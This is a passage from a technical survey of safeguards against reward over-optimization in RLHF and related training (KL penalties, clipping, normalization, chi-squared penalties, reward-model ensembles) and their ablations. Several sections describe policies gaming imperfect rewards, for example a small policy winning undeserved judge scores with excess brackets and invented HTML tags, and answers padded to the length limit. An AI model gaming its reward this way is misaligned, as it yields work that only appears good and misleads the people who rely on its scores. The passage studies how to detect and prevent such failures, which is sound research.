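The proof works by raising the total probability of all scores above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the mean, because a probability of c/t has moved to scores above t. The resulting KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/F̄(t)). Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. With the e^−√s tail and c = 100, the divergence is 0.94 nats at a threshold of 10,000, 0.10 at a million and 0.01 at 100 million, while the mean rises by about 100 in each case. With a normal tail, the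 divergence would grow with t instead.

A further theorem extends the result to language models, where each token is added to the text and the reward depends only on the finished answer. If true quality is light-tailed but errors make the measured reward heavy-tailed, some policies have almost no KL divergence from the reference model and an enormous measured reward, but no more true quality than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The term describes training that fails to improve the model, which is different from a collapse, in which the policy gets worse.

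### Why light tails are not enough

If the reward is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise. For a standard normal reward, the largest possible rise at a divergence of d nats is √(2d), which is 1.37 when d is 0.944. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β falls to zero. Under those assumptions, a weaker penalty is eventually better, and over-optimization should not occur.

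Yet earlier experiments did find over-optimization, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption is at fault. In their example, quality V has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its error on middling answers, with V between −1 and 1, is normal with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, because the errors have a higher variance than quality. Selecting ever higher scores therefore brings average quality back to zero, the same as with no selection.

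### What this means for the other safeguards

Stopping a run at a KL limit restricts the same distance as the penalty, so the first theorem applies to it directly. A limit of 1 nat would allow the policy in the example, however large the error. In one OpenAI experiment, a KL penalty behaved much like early stopping. Heavy-tailed reward error is therefore a common cause of failure for the two safeguards, and distance from the reference is the coupling factor. Ending an update at a KL limit has the same weakness, except that the distance is measured from the previous policy.

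Some developers adjust the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence at a target. Kwa and colleagues expect that true quality will then end up near its starting level. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits a reward error and how severe the exploited errors are. Once the policy reaches the KL target, it can exploit more severe errors only by doing so less often or by lowering the quality of its normal answers. When the measured reward is large, lowering quality reduces that reward less than exploiting errors less often does. They argue this from a toy model and do not prove it.

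A KL monitor may also miss the problem by chance. A batch of 64 answers from the example policy has a 53% chance of containing no exploited answer, and then the usual estimate of the divergence is close to zero. A held-out judge that does not share the error would be more useful. With 500 validation questions, about five answers would be exploited, and the held-out score would stay flat while the training reward rose sharply, which is a clear warning.

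Rescaling all rewards by one fixed factor does not remove a heavy tail. Normalizing within a group of n answers limits the advantage to at most √(n − 1), so an answer overrated by a million pushes the policy no harder than one overrated by a hundred. But the overrated answer still gets the largest advantage, and the error distorts the advantages of the rest of the group. In the earlier group of eight answers with one mistaken score of 100, the three that correctly scored 1 get advantages of −0.36 and those that scored 0 get −0.39, so training discourages good and bad answers almost equally.

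Clipping does little to slow the growth of a long answer's probability. Raising the probability of the 100-token answer from e^−100 to 1% requires each token's probability to grow by a factor of about 2.6. With this growth limited to a factor of 1.2 per batch, that takes six batches, provided the answer appears in each.

### When the reward has a maximum

Capping the reward prevents unlimited gains. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving 1% of probability to any answer raises the average reward by at most 0.01. More generally, for a KL divergence of d nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise to √(d/2), which is 0.69 when d is 0.944. Programs that check answers and return 0 or 1 cap the reward by design.

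But a bounded reward can still be wrong. If the reference model already fools the checker in 1% of its answers, a policy that always fools it can have a KL divergence of only log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the reference model. That policy would get the maximum measured reward even though its true reward may be zero. Kwa and colleagues add that capping the reward can introduce error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

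The shape of the distribution still matters when rewards are capped. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) study how to choose among several sampled answers with an imperfect reward model, without training. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum, a different definition from the one above. They find that the exponential weighting implied by a KL penalty works well when high scores are rare, and that a more cautious linear weighting is safer when high scores are common.

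### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. Light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove that the errors are also light-tailed.

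A sample of 16,000 answers mostly captures events more common than about e^−10, so it provides little evidence about an answer with probability e^−100. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. Using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03, which makes it a very poor exploit. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so better exploits may exist.

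Later measurements mostly agree for ordinary answers. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, gave to text a small Llama model had written on competition mathematics problems. In all nine additional cases, a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores, although the rest of each distribution was irregular.

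Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor checked whether their estimates were stable. Zhou tested toxicity scores using a tail index that is zero for exponential decay and positive for heavy tails. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000, so small samples are weak evidence for either heavy or light tails. Scores confined to the range from 0 to 1 also gave false readings of heavy tails, which disappeared on a log-odds scale.

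The tail may also change once a policy starts to exploit the reward model. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to attack the same Skywork model with strings of tokens that need not make sense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The attack was artificial, since the reward model received the answer's token numbers without the prompt. The experiment also measured the tail under the trained policy, whereas the theorems concern the tail under the reference policy. Still, a reward model that looks safe on ordinary answers can behave differently on answers from a policy trained to exploit it.

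### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

One proposed remedy keeps the penalty but measures distance differently. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = average of (p / p_ref) − 1

where p and p_ref are the probabilities of a whole answer and the average is over the policy's own answers. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows slowly when one answer becomes vastly more likely. For the policy that moves 1% onto an answer of probability e^−100, the KL divergence is 0.944 and the chi-squared divergence is about 2.7 × 10³⁹.

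This helps because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward can rise by at most σ × √χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. This bound holds even for heavy tails, as long as σ is finite. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar limit for Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²), when the tail is no heavier than e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. Their theorem covers the e^−√s tail but not power laws.

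Limiting the measured reward does not by itself protect true quality. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a result that does connect the two. Let r be the correlation between measured and true reward under the reference policy, and measure each improvement in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (measured improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

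With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a measured improvement of 0.9 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.375, while a measured improvement of 0.5 guarantees only that true reward falls by no more than 0.125. The theorem does not show that training can make this lower bound positive. A developer who cannot observe the true reward must also estimate r.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies a different situation, learning from a fixed set of human preferences with bounded rewards. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy can make an answer up to exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference policy does, where R is the maximum reward. Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this limit to 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. Huang and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as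 any policy whose answers the data cover well, given enough data and a model that can represent the best policy.

Huang and colleagues give an example with four possible answers. A safe answer has probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare answers, one perfect and one worthless, have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of preference pairs. The fourth answer is common and worthless. The data may well contain neither rare answer, in which case the reward model can confuse the two. If it does, with n = 100 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty puts about 60% of the probability on the worthless rare answer, and the true average reward falls from 0.255 to 0.20. With the combined penalty, that answer gets about 3%, and the true average reward rises to 0.47. Comparing the penalties at equal β favors the combined one, because a KL penalty with β = 0.2 reaches 0.42. Huang and colleagues also make the stronger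 claim that no choice of β lets the KL penalty match their method as n grows.

The measured benefit in language-model training is smaller than these examples suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. They ran each setting with five random seeds and reported the median for the best coefficient.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
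|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Having some penalty mattered far more here than which penalty was used. Zhang and colleagues found a clearer difference between penalties when they deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising their size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. In GRPO training with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then fell sharply, while with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off. GRPO usually normalizes rewards within each group, so the fall suggests that normalization did not neutralize the extreme rewards. However, they used the same coefficient throughout, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger. A larger coefficient on the KL penalty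 might have closed some of the gap.

A chi-squared penalty is a stronger version of the KL penalty, not an additional safeguard. It uses the same log-probabilities from the trainer and the reference model, so an error in either can still make it fail.

### Stopping at a provably safe time

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that does not use KL divergence. They represent a policy as a point in a many-sided solid, with coordinates that give how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Measured and true reward each define a direction in that space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving the policy in the direction of the measured reward at first raises both. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to turn along it, which still raises the measured reward but may lower the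 true one.

Each turn reduces the measured reward gained per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the angle between the rewards is at most θ, training is safe until this rate falls below sin θ times its highest possible value. If θ is 30 degrees, a developer would stop when the rate drops below half the maximum. If the rate falls steadily, no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case.

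They tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids, where true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ. This is a serious problem for language models, because the angle gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. A developer who estimates θ from ordinary samples would miss the overrated answer, which has probability e^−100, and would see the large reward from exploiting it as a reason to continue training.

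### From the theorems to a training run

The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that bad policies exist within a KL limit, but training may not find them. A policy learns from answers it has sampled, and it would need about 10⁴³ samples to see an answer of probability e^−100 once. It can reach such an answer only through more common ones that share some of the same flaw and also score well. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on training dynamics, and they think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow large under an ordinary KL penalty. In that case, a KL limit would at least trigger.

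The proofs also assume that the probability of each answer can be adjusted separately. In a real network, the same weights produce every answer, so an update that favours one overrated phrase may spread it to many other answers. That could do more damage than the 1% in the example, but would also be easier to notice.

Finally, the theorems assume that the program computes every probability correctly. They describe how a wrong reward can make training fail even when the KL penalty works. Their guarantees don't cover runs in which the sampler and trainer compute different probabilities for the same output, and such runs can fail even if the reward is perfect.

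## Ablation studies with learned reward models

An ablation removes or changes one component of a training recipe and compares the results. Every learned reward model makes some errors, so ablations in RLHF can show how well the safeguards work, separately and together, when the reward is wrong.

### What removing a safeguard can show

Removing one safeguard measures what it adds while the others are working, which can miss the value of two safeguards that overlap. Suppose judges prefer a policy's answers to human-written ones 60% of the time when training uses both a KL penalty and early stopping, 60% with either one alone, and 20% with neither. Removing either safeguard alone doesn't change the preference rate, but removing both lowers it by 40 percentage points.

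The interaction puts a number on this relation:

interaction = both − first alone − second alone + neither

In the example, the interaction is 60 − 60 − 60 + 20 = −40, and the negative sign means the safeguards overlap. With results of 70, 40, 30 and 20 it would be +20, so each safeguard would achieve more when the other was present. The calculation needs all four results, but an experimenter who starts from the full recipe and removes one component at a time never measures the result with both safeguards removed.

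A safeguard that stays on in every run can also distort the comparison. If clipping already keeps the policy from drifting, removing the KL penalty will seem harmless, even though it may be harmful when training without clipping.

### A KL penalty that acts like early stopping

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of every run, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. Finally, they trained policies against a proxy with PPO and scored the results with the gold model. The gap between the two scores shows how far the policy is exploiting errors in the proxy, which an ordinary RLHF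 run cannot reveal.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this formula fitted the results:

gold score = d × (a − c × log d)

The constants a and c depend on the proxy, and the peak comes at d = exp(a/c − 1). The formula implies that a policy gets 95% of the maximum gain at half the optimal KL divergence, 92% at twice the optimum, and 61% at four times. Beyond about 7.4 times, the policy is worse than it was at the start. Larger proxies had a smaller c and about the same a, so they peaked at a higher KL divergence.

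Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the KL divergence level off earlier but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. A run held at 30 nats by the penalty would therefore produce a policy as good as one from an unpenalized run stopped at 30 nats. The penalty did raise the *proxy* score at a given divergence, so a developer comparing runs by training reward would have seen an improvement that was absent from the gold score.

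Under these conditions, if a developer uses both a penalty and a KL limit, only the tighter one has an effect. Using both helps if one is too loose by mistake, but not if the reward model is worse than expected. If the peak comes at a quarter of the divergence for which the developer set both controls, the policy loses 39% of the achievable gain, the same as with either control alone. The two therefore acted as a single layer of protection against over-optimization in this experiment. Stopping when a held-out score falls can add protection, because a good enough judge can find the peak wherever it is.

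PPO's limit on how fast the policy changes was active in every run, including those without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues note that this limit also slowed the drift from the starting model. It seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why. They warn that their result on KL penalties may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

### When the penalty does more than stop the run early

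In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave an early reason to doubt that stopping training sooner is always equivalent to using a stronger KL penalty. A policy partway through training may be worse than the best policy at the same KL divergence, so they trained roughly to convergence at each penalty strength instead of comparing checkpoints from one run.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) came close to a direct test in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by applying early stopping to every run, with and without a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences and later judged how often the policy's answer beat a standard one.

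| Training, all with early stopping | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 points on top of early stopping. Part of this gain may come from the search for the best penalty strength, since the runs without a penalty had no such setting to tune. But the gain appeared at all three model sizes, and the result at 1.5 billion parameters comes from three repetitions of the whole pipeline, including new reward models.

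Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, whereas PPO's clipping was active throughout the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. Clipping may therefore have partly substituted for the penalty in the 2022 runs, which would mean that the two safeguards overlap. The models, algorithms and judges also differed, so only an experiment that varies both safeguards in one set-up could confirm this.

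Reference resets give stronger evidence that distance from the starting model does not determine quality. This method, like the iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath*, periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. If training always found the best policy for its objective, resets would add nothing beyond a weaker penalty. Each round would reweight answers by exp(U/β), where U is the measured reward, so i rounds would reweight them by exp(iU/β), the same as a single round with penalty β/i.

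When Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts, resets beat every penalty strength they tried. The policy trained with resets won 78.1% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 62.2% for the one trained with a fixed reference. Resets also won clearly for two of three other models and roughly tied for the third. The researchers attribute the advantage of resets to long rounds, which they say lead the policy to regions where small changes in its weights barely affect the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. In the Pythia 1B run, the gradient's size and the reward model's error did fall together.

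Other comparisons of reward against KL divergence give mixed results. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with the alternative algorithm the paper is named after, and reports very similar curves for the two as the penalty strength varies. Those curves use a reward model's score, so they are weak evidence of true quality. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. Sampling many answers and keeping the best came close to that limit on safety and summarization tasks, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. The same divergence can therefore yield quite different amounts of reward, and a KL limit that suits one training method may be wrong for another.

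The penalty can also have a large effect when a weak language model does the scoring. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on grade-school mathematics using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer and scored responses from 1 to 5. A policy of the same size started at 37.5% accuracy and ended at 1.9% without a penalty and 55.5% with one. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy ended at 20.7% without a penalty and 24.2% with one, a small gap given the variation between seeds. Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. Its true accuracy peaked early, so stopping training based on a held-out score would have avoided some of the damage.

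### Combining the penalty with a check on the advantage

Reward errors harm training by distorting the advantage. If the reward model wrongly scores a bad answer above the group average, that answer gets a positive advantage and the update makes it more likely. Neither normalization nor clipping corrects the sign.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured how often a proxy reward model gives an advantage the opposite sign from a gold reward model. They trained policies with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of wrong signs grew during training. At high KL divergence, the proxy's accuracy in comparing the policy's own answers approached chance (50%).

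Their remedy, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to advantages whose sign is fragile. A typical reward model ends in a linear layer that multiplies a list of features h by weights w. The smallest change in w that could flip the sign of an answer's advantage A is

Δ = |A| / (distance between the answer's features and the group's average features)

and the method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious it is. Suppose two answers have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 10 from the average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.05, so with ε = 0.04 the first keeps 92% of its weight and the second only 20%.

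Ono and colleagues varied SignCert-PO and the KL penalty together, again with Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries. SignCert-PO raised the win rate from 21% to 60% with a penalty of 0.01, and it also helped at 0.005. At 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without it. The check on the advantage therefore needed a large enough penalty to help, and it made that penalty much more effective, which is the pattern of a positive interaction.

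Early stopping could not have closed the gap. With a penalty of 0.01 and no check, the gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats, and the policy at that peak was still worse than SignCert-PO's final policy. However, Ono and colleagues used the gold model's win rate to choose settings for every method, and a developer without a gold model could not choose them as reliably.

### Normalization, clipping and the penalty in a 7B model

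*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), from Fudan University and ByteDance, reports the most detailed early ablation of PPO's components for language models. The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model that could already follow instructions and trained it on 20,000 queries about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. They sampled answers in batches of 128 and trained on 32 at a time, so several updates could use the same batch and clipping could take effect.

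With ordinary PPO, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the answers correspondingly better. Because the reward kept rising, a rule that stopped the run when training reward fell would never have triggered. Zheng and colleagues call this result "pattern collapse", though it is usually called over-optimization. Three other measurements revealed the problem: the KL divergence from the starting model rose, the answers became longer, and their perplexity fell, meaning that the text became more predictable. The distribution of rewards also developed a long tail, which is consistent with the experiment where a policy trained to attack the reward model produced heavy-tailed rewards.

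The team then tried several ways of controlling the scores:

- Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation left training much as it was before.
- Normalizing rewards and capping them within a fixed range made training more stable for a while. With a cap of 0.3, length and KL divergence still drifted upward, which suggested that the same failure would come later.
- Normalizing and capping advantages had a similar effect, but the cap was harder to choose.

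Combining these measures could make training worse, because operations on the advantage conflicted with operations on the value network. Two combinations converged: scaling rewards while capping changes in the value network, or normalizing and capping both rewards and advantages. Zheng and colleagues advise against mixing the two approaches. A developer therefore cannot assume that a measure that seems helpful alone will be harmless when added to others.

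Changing the range for clipping the probability ratio had little effect. Only a penalty on KL divergence or an entropy bonus, which rewards variety in the policy's choices, gave lasting stability. The KL penalty had a strength of 0.05. Anthropic researchers had earlier used 0.001 and seen no significant effect, so testing a penalty at only one strength can fail to reveal its benefit.

In one experiment, the team also changed the probability ratio to compare the policy with the reference model instead of the previous policy. Adding this change to the KL penalty made training even steadier but reduced the final quality. Both measures then limited how far the policy could move from the reference model, which probably left it too little room to improve.

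Early in training, length and perplexity changed in the same way in every variant, and Zheng and colleagues suspect a bias in the reward model. Their check of the Chinese test examples on which the reward model disagreed most with human annotators supports this: the model had scored the notably longer answer higher, even though that answer often contained invented facts. A bias toward length reaches the policy through the reward, so no form of normalization or clipping would be expected to remove it. The shared pattern is what a common cause would produce, but the evidence is indirect because nobody retrained the policies with an unbiased reward model.

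The final recipe normalized and capped rewards, added a KL penalty, and trained the value network before the policy. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. These experiments show which combinations worked but do not isolate most interactions between safeguards. The team also chose settings more for stability than for the quality of the finished model.

### Clipping and entropy as substitutes for the reference model

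Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared a KL penalty with an entropy bonus by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with a KL penalty was stable, while all models with an entropy bonus quickly over-optimized. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilized the smallest and largest models, but the bonus does not explain the smallest model's stability, because results were similar without it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized with every bonus they tried, even at a twentieth of the original rate.

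The difference arises because a strong KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model, which writes sensible text, while a strong entropy bonus pulls it toward choosing all possible answers equally often. Nearly all of those answers are nonsense, and the bonus does not discourage answers that the reference model would almost never give.

Çağatan and Akgün also tested whether clipping could make up for the missing reference. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, they narrowed the clipping range to as little as 10⁻⁴, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a hundredth of a percent per batch. The KL divergence between successive policies still grew, and the policy still over-optimized. One likely reason is that clipping does not affect the first update on a batch, however narrow the range.

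When the KL penalty was too weak, PPO still kept the difference between successive policies small, but the policy eventually over-optimized. Limiting each update therefore did not protect against a wrong reward. Clipping and the KL penalty are complementary, since a run can need both a limit on each step and a limit on the total distance from the reference policy. Each setting had only one random seed, so the odd behaviour of the middle-sized model may partly be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which failed under all six entropy settings.

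### Reward-model ensembles

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL penalty restricts the policy without correcting the reward, and argues for improving the reward signal itself. One way to do that is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores of several reward models. Averaging is simple, but one model that scores an answer far too high can still raise the average. A worst-case ensemble uses the lowest score, so its score is too high only if every model's score is. An uncertainty-weighted ensemble subtracts a penalty from the average when the models' scores differ.

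The same arithmetic applies to the worst-case version as to a set of backup pumps. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 20% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same answer with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. If a tenth of each model's errors are common to all five, the beta-factor model gives 0.02 + 0.18⁵, or about 0.02, which is 63 times as high.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a corresponding result for ensembles in general. If the members' errors average out to zero, training against a large enough ensemble approaches the result of training against the true reward. Adding members does not remove errors that they all share. The proof also shows why ensembles and KL penalties complement each other. The best policy weights an answer with score U by exp(U/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Overrating an answer by e therefore multiplies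 its probability relative to correctly scored answers by exp(e/β). With e = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the factor is 7.4. Halving the error or doubling the penalty reduces it to 2.7, and doing both reduces it to 1.6.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested how much real reward models have in common. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. They did this at three model sizes for each of three tasks. The 25 reward models in each group had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data. But as a policy was trained against one of them, the others' scores increasingly diverged from that model's, especially if they had been fine-tuned from a different language model.

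Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were more diverse. On Reddit summaries, picking the best of 64 answers with a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five reward models built from the same base model reached 87.3%, and one built from five separate base models reached 90%. In RLHF, the more diverse ensemble gave a better reward at a given KL divergence and had the fewest cases where a separate judge's score fell during training. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that better reward models and the KL penalty are complementary.

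Even in diverse ensembles, the members shared errors. When the policy was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers became lists, compared with only about 8% of the preferred answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Policies trained against individual members showed the same patterns, so the ensemble had no disagreement to detect.

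The likely explanation is that reward models disagree about borderline answers but can all make the same mistake on answers far from their training data. A KL penalty keeps the policy closer to familiar answers, where disagreement is a more useful warning. This resembles the result for SignCert-PO, which stopped working when the penalty was too weak. Both methods make better use of the reward, but they still need a limit on how far the policy moves from the reference model.

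The newer results for ensembles are less favourable. Ono and colleagues compared a single reward model with an uncertainty-weighted ensemble of three smaller ones, then used a gold judge to compare the policies' answers with human-written ones.

| Policy and task | Starting model | One reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
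| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The ensemble was worse than the single reward model on every summary task. On general instructions, it prevented the decline that the single model caused but left the policy about as good as it was before training. The ensemble's members were smaller so that its total size would match the single model's, which may have made each member less accurate. Three weak reward models with similar faults can evidently be worse than one stronger model, but larger members did not help Pythia 1B, and most of the ensemble results come from one seed.

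Shared errors can also affect the model used to decide when to stop training. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more over-optimization. A developer who relied on the larger reward model could therefore have continued training after PaLM 2 was already rating earlier policies higher, even though the larger model was not used to train the policies.

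## Ablation studies with automatically checked answers

A program that checks answers makes far fewer mistakes than a learned reward model, which is one reason developers give for dropping the KL penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that a checker, unlike a reward model, should stay accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model. *DAPO* (2025) adds that a policy has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason at length.

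Neither team compared runs with and without the penalty. Their arguments mostly concern over-optimization, but the penalty can also slow a collapse unrelated to the reward, which a checker does not prevent. Without the penalty, stability depends mostly on normalization and clipping, often over longer runs. DAPO allows answers of up to 20,480 tokens, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained one model for 7,400 steps in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Some recipes keep the penalty, including the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

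### Mistakes that a checker still makes

An automatic checker scores only the final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found that models often got true-or-false questions right through faulty reasoning, so the researchers removed many of these questions from their training data. They also describe responses that reached the correct result, continued with needless text up to the length limit, and still earned full marks.

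Length limits can cause the opposite error, because a recipe that penalizes every answer cut off at the limit also penalizes sound reasoning that ran long. When DAPO excluded such answers from the update, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 30% to 36%, a larger gain than it got from changing the clipping range. DAPO also rewrote questions so that every answer was a whole number, which makes the checker less likely to misread a correct one.

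These errors affect normalization and the sign of the advantage, just as a reward model's errors do, so the shared cause is smaller but remains. DAPO also reports that the final training reward often correlated little with validation accuracy, so training reward is a poor guide to when to stop, even with a good checker.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 or 1, each question then contributes to the objective

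σ × (average clipped ratio of correct answers − average clipped ratio of wrong answers)

Without the division, the factor in front would be σ². A question with one correct answer in eight has σ = 0.331, and one with four correct has σ = 0.5. The division therefore raises the lopsided question's weight from 44% to 66% of the even one's. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this extra weight on lopsided groups a difficulty bias.

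Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by answer length. Dividing by length spreads a wrong answer's penalty over all its tokens, so a long wrong answer receives less penalty per token than a short one. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both algorithms. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, at similar accuracy. But they never removed one division without the other, and the effect on length probably comes from removing the division by length. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about normalization as a safeguard.

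They also inspected five open-source implementations of PPO and found the division by length in all of them. Teams that never shared data or models could therefore have had the same bias in their runs, which engineers call a coupling of design.

Liu, Liu and colleagues separately tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. On easy problems, nearly all rewards soon became equal, so their standard deviation shrank and dividing by it made training unstable. Removing the division helped. On hard problems, rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference.

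Easy data are risky when a program normalizes advantages over the whole batch, because the few wrong answers get large negative advantages. If 95% of the answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.22 and each wrong answer gets an advantage of about −4.4. If 99% are right, each wrong answer gets about −10. When the program normalizes within groups of eight instead, no advantage can exceed 2.65 in size.

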